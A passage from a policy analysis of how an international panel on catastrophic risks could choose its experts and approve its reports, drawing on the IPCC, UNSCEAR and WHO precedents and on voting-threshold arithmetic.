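A panel could save time by keeping a standing roster, a list of experts whom it has already vetted and who have agreed to serve at short notice. The IPCC does something loosely similar. It invites unsuccessful nominees to review the reports for which they were nominated, and it announced in its call for authors that it also planned to draw on all nominees for expert meetings. But these nominees have not promised to drop their other work in an emergency, and their employers have not agreed to release them.

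The director-general of the World Health Organization keeps a roster of experts under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease. Each member state can have one person added to the roster, and the director-general picks an emergency committee from it when an outbreak looks serious. The committee on Covid-19 first met about three weeks after the WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan. The WHO had used the roster to bring experts together quickly, but they were divided and lacked data, and the WHO waited another eight days before declaring an emergency.

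UNSCEAR is another example of how choosing members in advance does not guarantee quick results. Its delegations were in place when the Fukushima Daiichi power station failed in March 2011, but the committee did not send the General Assembly a summary of its findings until the autumn of 2013. Measuring doses takes time, and a committee that meets for about a week each year cannot easily issue urgent advice.

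A roster saves only the time a panel would have spent choosing members. It could have cut the AI panel's ten months to fewer than five, but it could have cut the IPCC's 52 months only to about 47. A panel for emergencies would therefore also need permission to publish short findings without government approval. The AI panel can already do this, and it published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in within three months of the incident.

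If the roster lists 400 people and an emergency needs ten, the official who picks the ten can influence the result almost as much as the chair of a commission. The panel could limit this power by publishing the roster and naming a coordinator for each hazard in advance. It would also have to update everyone's declarations of interest each year, since an AI researcher who was at a university when she joined may now work for the company under investigation.

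Ferreira's employer could agree beforehand to release her for thirty days. But having her on the roster would help little if the emergency were a crop disease and the roster had no plant pathologist. The coordinator should be able to add outsiders, provided they declare their interests before they start and the panel publishes the reason for choosing them.

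## Whether governments act on panels whose members they chose

Governments can ignore even a report that arrives on time. Supporters of government nomination argue that they are less likely to ignore a report they helped to make, because they feel some ownership of it. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A government that takes part in making a report comes to accept its findings.
2. A government that accepts the findings is more likely to use them.
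3. Nominating experts is one of the kinds of participation that lead to acceptance.

The third premise could be false even if the first two are true. De Pryck quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, in *Governmental Approval*, telling a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the panel's latest report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two members of the IPCC's bureau, later gave the approval sessions similar credit. None of the three gave nomination as the reason.

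### Nomination and the other ways of taking part

Governments agree the outline of an IPCC report, nominate authors, comment in writing on drafts, and approve the summary line by line. De Pryck argues that their ownership of the report builds up throughout this process. When they agree the outline, governments can ask for what they need, but they can also keep subjects out, and oil-producing countries have sometimes resisted the term "fossil fuel" at that stage.

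Governments probably feel more ownership of a report when they review its drafts than when they nominate its authors, because reviewing requires officials to read the text. Hughes reports in her paper for the planned panel on antimicrobial resistance that commenting on drafts builds knowledge inside a government. A ministry could nominate an author in an afternoon and never read her chapter. A ministry that nominated nobody, but commented on the drafts and argued for specific sentences at the approval session, would know the report better and find it harder to disown.

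Some Caribbean states come close to this second pattern. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer 2026) examines governments' written comments on the IPCC's 2022 summary about limiting climate change. St Lucia, St Kitts and Nevis, and Jamaica all sent many comments, and an above-average share of St Lucia's were accepted even though it had few or no authors. These governments have good reason to use the report whoever writes it, because climate change threatens their countries' survival. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa 2025) also traces governments' attempts to shape the summary to their national interests.

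Having authors on the team seems to help a government get its comments accepted. Crippa and Bayer started with 4,954 comments and analysed about 3,600 that each made one substantive point about one passage. The IPCC's authors accepted 31% of comments and deleted something in response to 8%. In Crippa and Bayer's statistical model, a comment had a 43% chance of acceptance if none of the responsible authors was an academic working in the commenting country, and a 63% chance if about a third of them were. The model allows for some countries writing better comments and some passages being easier to change.

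This result is based on where authors work, not on who nominated them, so a professor at an American university counts as American even if a university put her forward. Authors who worked outside universities and research institutes, including those in ministries, showed no clear favouritism, so direct government pressure is an unlikely explanation. Crippa and Bayer suggest instead that academics hope for appointments at home or research money in their own fields.

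Their experiment did not confirm the pattern. They showed invented comments to IPCC authors and randomly varied which government had supposedly sent them. Among the 113 academics whose answers they analysed, comments attributed to the home government did no better than those attributed to a foreign one. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and authors deciding alone may behave differently from a chapter team.

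Bert Bolin remarked that countries distrust assessments in which their own people took no part. That is a reason to include members from many countries, but not necessarily to have governments nominate them. A Bolivian scientist gives Bolivia an author even if Guatemala made the nomination.

### What happens in an approval session

An approval session usually lasts about five days. Staff project the summary onto a screen and highlight the passage under discussion. The authors responsible for that passage sit on the podium and explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the authors judge whether each change fits the full report.

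If a few delegations still object, the chair sends them to work out new wording with the authors in a "huddle", often at the back of the hall or in a corridor. A wider dispute goes to a "contact group", which is chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country and can take days. The new wording then goes back to the full session, which accepts it if no one objects. If delegates cannot agree, they can record the disagreement, for example in a footnote, or delete the passage.

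Governments dislike being named in a footnote. In 1995, Saudi Arabia dropped an objection when it faced being the only country named in one (Hughes, *The Politics of Approval*). Authors also have some power. The philosopher John Broome recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 summary, but became more cooperative when its authors threatened to resign (De Pryck).

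Most changes to IPCC policymaker summaries are small, and many make the text clearer. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) followed one summary through all its revisions. It found that the summary's authors had made most of the changes linked to government comments before the approval session opened, mainly for clarity and scientific rigour. During the session, delegates focused more on policy relevance and on adding examples. Field, a co-author of the study, called the process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* He had co-chaired one of the working groups, so he was partly judging his own work.

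The summaries also get longer during approval. The 2022 summary on limiting climate change grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

What governments delete from a summary matters more than its length. In 2014, authors wanted to show greenhouse gas emissions for groups of countries at different income levels. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and some developing countries with growing emissions feared that negotiators would use the new groups against them. A contact group met over three days without agreement, and delegates deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. The authors published the figures in *Science*, and the analysis stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. The United States, China and Saudi Arabia also weakened the message of the 2023 synthesis summary, according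 to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

These cases weaken the second premise. Governments may accept a summary because they have removed the findings that would have put the most pressure on them to act.

Government approval does not necessarily make a summary milder than the science, however. A study by Galiani and colleagues, discussed in Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, used three AI language models to compare the IPCC's texts and found that the summaries for policymakers leaned towards more extreme conclusions than the technical summaries. But scientists choose what goes into the draft for policymakers, so comparing the finished documents cannot show what governments changed.

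Few governments take a large part in the sessions. According to *The Politics of Approval*, an average of 111 governments have attended the approval of a synthesis report. Of the 177 countries that attended at least once, 104 were represented by a single delegate, who cannot sit in the main hall and a contact group at the same time. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions at the three working groups' latest approval sessions, in 2021 and 2022. If governments gain ownership by taking part, most gain rather little.

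### What governments did with the findings

There is less evidence about what happens after approval. Hughes's paper on antimicrobial resistance draws on more than 40 interviews, a survey of authors, her observation of IPCC sessions and the first global stocktake, and discussions with other researchers, IPCC staff and authors. She reports that some focal points organise seminars for the whole government when a report appears, and that some parliaments discuss it. Many developing countries rely on the reports to set national priorities because they have no assessment of their own. But most focal points work in environment or climate departments or weather offices, and may have little authority over a finance ministry.

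This is useful evidence of how findings reach officials, but it does not measure how many laws or budgets changed as a result. It also does not compare governments that nominated authors with those that did not.

The use of panel reports in international negotiations is easier to trace. A table in the IPCC's 2007 report, known as the Bali Box, suggested how rich and poor countries might share emission cuts. Negotiators at that year's climate summit in Bali discussed it at length but rejected the approach. Scientists had paid little attention to the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C before governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement in 2015 and invited the IPCC to report on it. Governments used the resulting 2018 report partly because they had requested it, and it helped to establish the goal in both research and negotiations.

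The cases below separate nomination from approval.

| Panel or report | Did governments nominate the experts? | Did governments approve the text? | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC's first report, 1990 | Seldom: most authors put themselves forward | Yes | Negotiated the 1992 climate convention |
| IPCC's report on 1.5°C, 2018 | Often, alongside other nominators | Yes | Approved it, but four opposed "welcoming" it at a climate summit |
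| UNSCEAR | Yes, as delegates | Yes, through their delegates | Relied on it for safety standards |
| International Commission on Radiological Protection | No | No | Japan takes its advice into account in its laws |
| Academies' review of the IPCC, 2010 | No | No | Adopted several recommendations within two months |
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | No | No | Created the IPCC instead |

The 1990 report counts against government nomination, because it was arguably the IPCC's greatest success and came before governments had much control over who wrote the panel's reports. Governments did approve the summaries, and delegates from 35 countries went through the one on climate science at a three-day meeting with its authors. That fits the view that approval matters more than nomination, but many governments already wanted a convention and might have negotiated one anyway.

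Governments sometimes act on advice without nominating its authors or approving its text, as they did with the radiation commission and the academies' review. Circumstances favoured both, since radiation regulators share a technical background with the commission's members, and governments had asked for the review. The Brundtland Commission's definition of sustainable development also spread without government nomination or approval. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases worked without them as well and failed, but it also lacked money and a government mandate.

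The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming is the clearest evidence against the first premise. Member governments could object to its summary line by line before approving it. The United States took part in the approval, then asked for the meeting's record to state that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate summit later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have welcomed the report.

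Approval may still have limited what governments could say. A government that has agreed to a sentence in front of other delegations looks inconsistent if it calls that sentence false in a negotiation. De Pryck also notes that campaign groups use the approved summaries as evidence in court cases about climate policy. So approval can help others hold a government to a finding it would prefer to ignore. Nomination does not help them in this way, because nominating an author does not commit a government to what she writes.

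### Experiments on trust

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether officials or the public trust a panel more when governments, academies or an independent body choose its members.

The closest experiment concerns a Dutch citizens' assembly on climate, which met in 2025 and largely chose its own experts. In *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik told a random half of their respondents that the assembly's members had decided which experts to invite, and told the other half only that experts had informed the meetings. Their abstract gives no sample size or result. Even a large effect might not carry over to a UN panel, since citizens choosing experts are quite different from ministries nominating them.

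Other researchers have used conjoint experiments, in which people judge descriptions that differ at random in several features. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2022) used one in Germany and the United States to study what makes international organisations legitimate, varying features such as their authority. Seyd et al. used the method in Britain and the United States to study trust in scientists who advise governments. Either design could also vary who nominated the experts.

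Fritz, Losi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 22,000 people in 22 countries about experts' role in governing technologies that would deliberately alter the climate. Independent funding and transparency were among the qualities that made experts trustworthy to respondents. In some countries, people who preferred to give experts authority also tended to distrust political elites. News that a minister had nominated the experts might well reduce public trust in those countries, even if it reassured the ministry.

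Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment with members of the public, but the ownership argument is mainly about officials. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in trust between two versions would require about 1,600 people per version, and researchers could not easily recruit that many officials who deal with such panels.

### Whether a panel could make catastrophic risk a partisan issue

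A panel that ministries trust could still annoy many voters. In an online discussion of the Bressler and Alstott proposal, one commenter warned that an IPCC-like body might make catastrophic risk as politically divisive as climate change. Populist parties could present its reports as orders from a global elite. This would do the most harm where governments need broad support for difficult measures, such as restraining AI development. The commenter preferred efforts led by individual countries.

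Bressler replied that the IPCC had been a target of political division over climate, not a cause of it. He thought it had made the basic science harder to dispute, and said that even opponents of climate policy often stress that they accept its key findings. He expected national assessments to complement an international one, as they do for climate. He added that the biodiversity platform, IPBES, had not, to his knowledge, faced credible accusations of polarising its subject since it was founded in 2012. The commenter agreed that the IPCC had not caused the division, but doubted that IPBES was a fair test, because hardly anyone in American politics cares about biodiversity.

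International data partly support Bressler. Cologna et al. (2025) found that the link between political orientation and trust in scientists differs from country to country. Every country sees the same IPCC reports, so domestic politics must account for much of the difference. But people tend to trust climate scientists less than scientists in general, according to several studies cited in *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the plan for an American experiment. A bitter public argument may therefore damage trust in the experts, whoever started it.

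The United States withdrew from IPBES and many other international bodies in January 2026, which weakens Bressler's example. A panel can evidently become a target even if most voters have never heard of it. Because the withdrawals covered so many bodies, they probably reflected hostility to international organisations in general more than anything IPBES had written. This is close to what the commenter feared. Such hostility is a particular problem for an AI panel, which needs access to American companies.

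Government nomination might reduce the danger in some countries. A scientist nominated by a conservative government could defend the panel to conservative voters, who may trust her more than a committee in Geneva. But if that government loses an election, its successor may distrust her because conservatives nominated her.

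## Choosing experts for a panel on several catastrophic hazards

No single nominator would know all the experts needed for a panel on several hazards. A defence ministry could suggest a physicist for a chapter on nuclear war, but it probably wouldn't know of a researcher at a small AI non-profit. The table gives a judgment for each hazard, based on the record of the panels compared so far. The judgment on asteroids and supervolcanoes is the least certain, because none of those panels covered them.

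| Hazard | Fits best | Fits worst | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Academy nomination, with an open call for retired officials | State delegation | SCOPE recruited American and Soviet scientists, some from a weapons laboratory. Nuclear-armed states could instruct their delegates to play down the danger. |
| Engineered pandemics | Open call, with public comment on the proposed members | State delegation | A government whose laboratory is under suspicion would choose some of the investigators, as China did in 2021. |
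| Advanced AI | Chair-selected commission, with an open call to widen the field | Government nomination | Bengio found writers at small research groups. Ministries mostly nominated officials. |
| Extreme climate change | Government nomination, open to other nominators | Chair-selected commission | Focal points already know many of the specialists. A commission would repeat the IPCC's work without its mandate. |
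| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Academy nomination, through scientific unions | State delegation | The fields are small and their unions know most of the specialists. Many states have nobody to send. |

A panel that recruited weapons physicists through academies would still have to negotiate their release with the laboratories.

The panel could recruit experts on extreme climate change from the IPCC's hundreds of authors. But Benjamin Preston, a coordinating lead author of two IPCC assessments, complains that the IPCC has said surprisingly little about catastrophe. In Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk*, he notes that the last assessment ran to more than 10,000 pages but used the words "catastrophic" and "existential" sparingly, and that the IPCC defines neither kind of risk. He suspects that authors may be holding back. He also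 thinks that scientists may lack the language for such risks, and that what counts as a catastrophe is partly a value judgment. Bolder authors might be less reticent, but the new panel's founders would still have to define catastrophic risk.

Some experts' work is relevant to several hazards. Lucía Ferreira's crop models apply to a nuclear war, a supervolcano and a large asteroid strike, because all three can block sunlight. If a separate group recruited for each hazard, each might leave it to the others to recruit a crop scientist. The panel could avoid this by reserving some seats for subjects that matter to several hazards, such as food, hospitals, trade and forecasting.

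### Other published designs

People who propose a catastrophic-risk panel usually say more about its purpose than about its members. Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’*, a note from the United Nations University, recalls that "we need an IPCC for existential risks" was a very common phrase at consultations he attended. He lists five such proposals, including Bressler and Alstott's, and describes each in a line without covering how to choose members.

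The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University tried its own design on a small scale. *Building a Science-Policy Interface* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023) drew on the work of people from more than 30 organisations in Asia, Africa, Europe and the Americas. Clarissa Rios Rojas also invited conference participants to join an expert group on governing these risks, according to *Building a science-policy interface*, a notice from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). This open call, which had no appointing authority, was quick and needed no ministry's consent, but it could reach only people who already attended such conferences. The group's members have since worked with several UN offices, according to CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR*, though no government is obliged to receive what they write.

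Scientific networks have also helped produce a report covering several hazards, *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023). It draws on a literature review and a survey, and was published by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), the International Science Council, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The people UNDRR credits include Alan Robock, who models nuclear winter, and Mike Hapgood, who studies space weather. So a UN agency and a few networks can find experts on several hazards without asking states to nominate them. However, a single report takes much less work than a standing panel, and the Simon Institute paid for the review and the survey.

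*Understanding and governing global systemic crises in the 21st century* (Wernli, Böttcher and colleagues, 2023), also on Day's list, proposes a high-level UN panel supported by a scientific commission. High-level UN panels usually consist of politicians and senior officials, so the founders would need a second procedure for choosing the scientists. *Connective tissue to tackle the global crises* (Obura, 2023) proposes task forces on single risks, such as the loss of polar ice sheets. That would make recruitment simpler, but somebody would still have to compare the risks. The Millennium Project's *200 Leaders Call for New UN Office to Coordinate Global Research* describes a UN Office of Strategic Threats, which would coordinate research on threats to humanity. Its experts would be staff rather than members, so UN recruiters would presumably choose them.

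Two proposals that cover only AI disagree about how closely to involve governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) recommends a commission of highly competent experts doing cutting-edge work, and warns that broad representation may make scientific agreement harder. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would have a large machine-learning conference lead, but also attributes the IPCC's credibility to governments' deep involvement in selecting experts. A research conference would lack that involvement unless it invited governments to take part.

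An open call is likely to draw a narrow field of applicants. Day observes that Western academics dominate research on catastrophic risk. He wants more diverse decision-makers, and cites a finding that diverse amateurs solve problems better than small groups of experts. That finding comes from a mathematical model, so it is weak support for letting amateurs judge how dangerous a virus is. It is better support for mixing experts from different disciplines.

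### A panel of 60 members

If one state withdraws from a panel with 60 seats, the estimated loss is the sum of the seats lost from each source. The loss from a source is the number of seats it fills, multiplied by the state's share of those seats and by the source's dependence on the state's government. A dependence of 1 means that all the state's experts from that source leave, and 0 means that they all stay.

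Suppose governments nominate all 60 members, the state's share is 15% and the dependence is 1. The panel then loses 60 × 0.15 × 1 = 9 members. If the share is still 15% but governments fill only 24 seats (dependence 1), academies 18 (0.3), an open call 12 (0.1) and the chair 6 (0.1), the panel loses 3.6 + 0.81 + 0.18 + 0.09, or about 4.7 members.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much an academy depends on its government, and the degree of dependence would differ between Britain and China. The next table varies the inputs one at a time.

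| Assumption | All seats from governments: members lost | Mixed panel: members lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| The state's share is 8%, not 15% | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| The state has 15% of government seats but 40% of the others | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Its academy is largely under state control (0.8) | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| It also stops many of its scientists from serving (0.6 for all non-government seats) | 9.0 | 6.8 |
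| Other nominators can replace most of its candidates (0.3 for government seats) | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The mixed panel loses 52% as many members as the panel it is compared with, even if the state's share changes across the whole panel. Mixing sources gives less protection if the other sources favour the same country, as they might on AI, or if the government employs the experts, as it often does on nuclear weapons.

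The last row is closest to the American case at the IPCC, where universities kept the loss of authors to roughly a fifth to a third. With a dependence of 0.3, reserving seats for academies, an open call and the chair to fill prevents the loss of only half a member. Most of the protection comes from letting other nominators fill a gap, which a panel can allow without quotas. For a poorer country without such universities, a dependence closer to 1 may be realistic.

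The formula counts members but doesn't account for their specialities. Losing just five of 60 members would leave Ferreira without a figure for the smoke if those five included the only two physicists who study burning cities. The panel should therefore name a substitute, preferably from another country, for each speciality that only one or two members cover.

### Objections to mixing the sources

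Drawing members from several sources can make it unclear who is accountable for the panel's mistakes. If the panel publishes a serious error, ministries can blame the members chosen by the academies, and the academies can blame those chosen by the chair. This is a strong objection to letting each source fill its own seats. It is much weaker if the sources only nominate and one elected bureau selects, as in the IPCC, because the bureau is then responsible for the whole list. However, the bureau's preferences, such as a liking for people it already knows, also affect all 60 seats.

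Governments would also bargain over quotas. If the rules reserve 24 seats for governments, some government will ask for 30. The IPCC has no quotas of this kind, but its members still argue about priority. In March 2026, 19 delegations proposed topics for a review of its rules (IPCC, 2026). Russia called the selection of experts for the current report unbalanced and wanted "unconditional priority" for those nominated by governments. Panama wanted priority for the participation of developing countries, and Kenya asked for balance within regions as well as between them. India and Saudi Arabia wanted to bar military institutions from becoming observers. On a panel that covered nuclear war, a similar rule would stop defence laboratories from nominating experts.

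Bargaining happens even without quotas, so abolishing them would not end it. Founders could limit it by fixing the numbers in the founding resolution and allowing no change until the first report is out. But the numbers could turn out to be wrong, perhaps because one hazard becomes more urgent, and the panel would be stuck with them for years. Japan told the IPCC that any extra selection criteria should be guidance, not formal rules. Following that advice, a bureau could publish a list of the expertise it lacks, as the ozone panel does, and aim for a rough mix, which is probably better than fixed quotas.

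Members from different sources may also have unequal standing. A ministry's nominee may have staff at home and direct access to the minister. Colleagues may treat the chair's six choices as an inner circle, or dismiss people from an open call as campaigners. Equal terms, equal votes and paid research help for members without staff would reduce the difference. The panel could also withhold nominators' names until it publishes its report, but outsiders would then have less information when commenting on the proposed members. If the panel allows a comment period, it should probably name the nominators at the start and accept some awkwardness among colleagues.

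### Twenty objections or one

Governments may still vote on what a panel writes, however it chooses its members. Under the Bressler and Alstott proposal, 90% of delegates would have to endorse each line of the summary for policymakers. With 195 delegates voting, a line would need 176 votes, so it would take 20 objections to block it, compared with one under consensus.

The delegate who wanted to cut Ferreira's estimate of lost harvests would therefore need 19 others to object. The nine nuclear-armed states could not remove it alone, but NATO's 32 members could. India, China and the United States have about two-fifths of the world's population, but together they would have only three of the 20 objections needed. Large states may refuse to join a panel on those terms, or join and ignore its reports.

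The 90% rule would block far fewer lines than consensus, even when objections are rare. If each of the 195 delegates had a 1% chance of objecting to a line, and they decided independently, only 14% of lines would draw no objection and pass by consensus, while almost none would draw the 20 objections needed to block them under the 90% rule. In practice, governments coordinate, and a lone objector often gives way when others press it. Consensus therefore blocks fewer lines than this calculation suggests, and an organised bloc can block lines more easily under the 90% rule.

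The effect of the 90% threshold also depends on turnout. On average, 111 delegates attend approvals of IPCC synthesis reports. If only that many voted, 12 objections would block a line under a threshold of 90% of votes cast, but no line could pass under a threshold of 90% of all 195 delegates, because 84 would be absent. When the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 for the AI panel's members, the 117 were 98% of the votes for or against, but only 61% of the membership. The founders should specify that the threshold applies to votes cast, and set a minimum turnout so that a small group cannot approve a report.

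A serious argument for consensus is that a government cannot later claim that others outvoted it. Saudi Arabia told the IPCC that consensus was central to the credibility of an intergovernmental scientific body. India held that without consensus there could be "no approval and no report". Britain wanted votes only on procedural questions. These governments might resist a 90% rule on a new panel, although the General Assembly could create the panel by majority vote, as it did the panel on nuclear war.

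Critics reply that consensus favours governments that want the risk to look small. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) made this complaint about the IPCC and expected a similar body for AI to face the same pressure. They expected AI developers to want their systems' risks played down too. It is still disputed whether governments have made the IPCC's summaries too mild. On a panel about catastrophes, however, the findings most worth publishing may concern outcomes that experts consider unlikely but cannot rule out, and a single government could easily object that such a finding is speculative.

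Bressler and Alstott want their panel to report disagreement and uncertainty among experts, and not necessarily to seek consensus. But a sentence reporting that experts disagree would need 176 votes like any other, so governments could still remove a minority opinion that the scientists had agreed to include. The panel could publish every line that won a majority but fell short of 90%, marked as not endorsed, with the vote count and the objectors' names. Twenty governments could still keep Ferreira's estimate out of the agreed summary, but readers would see that the other 175 had supported it.
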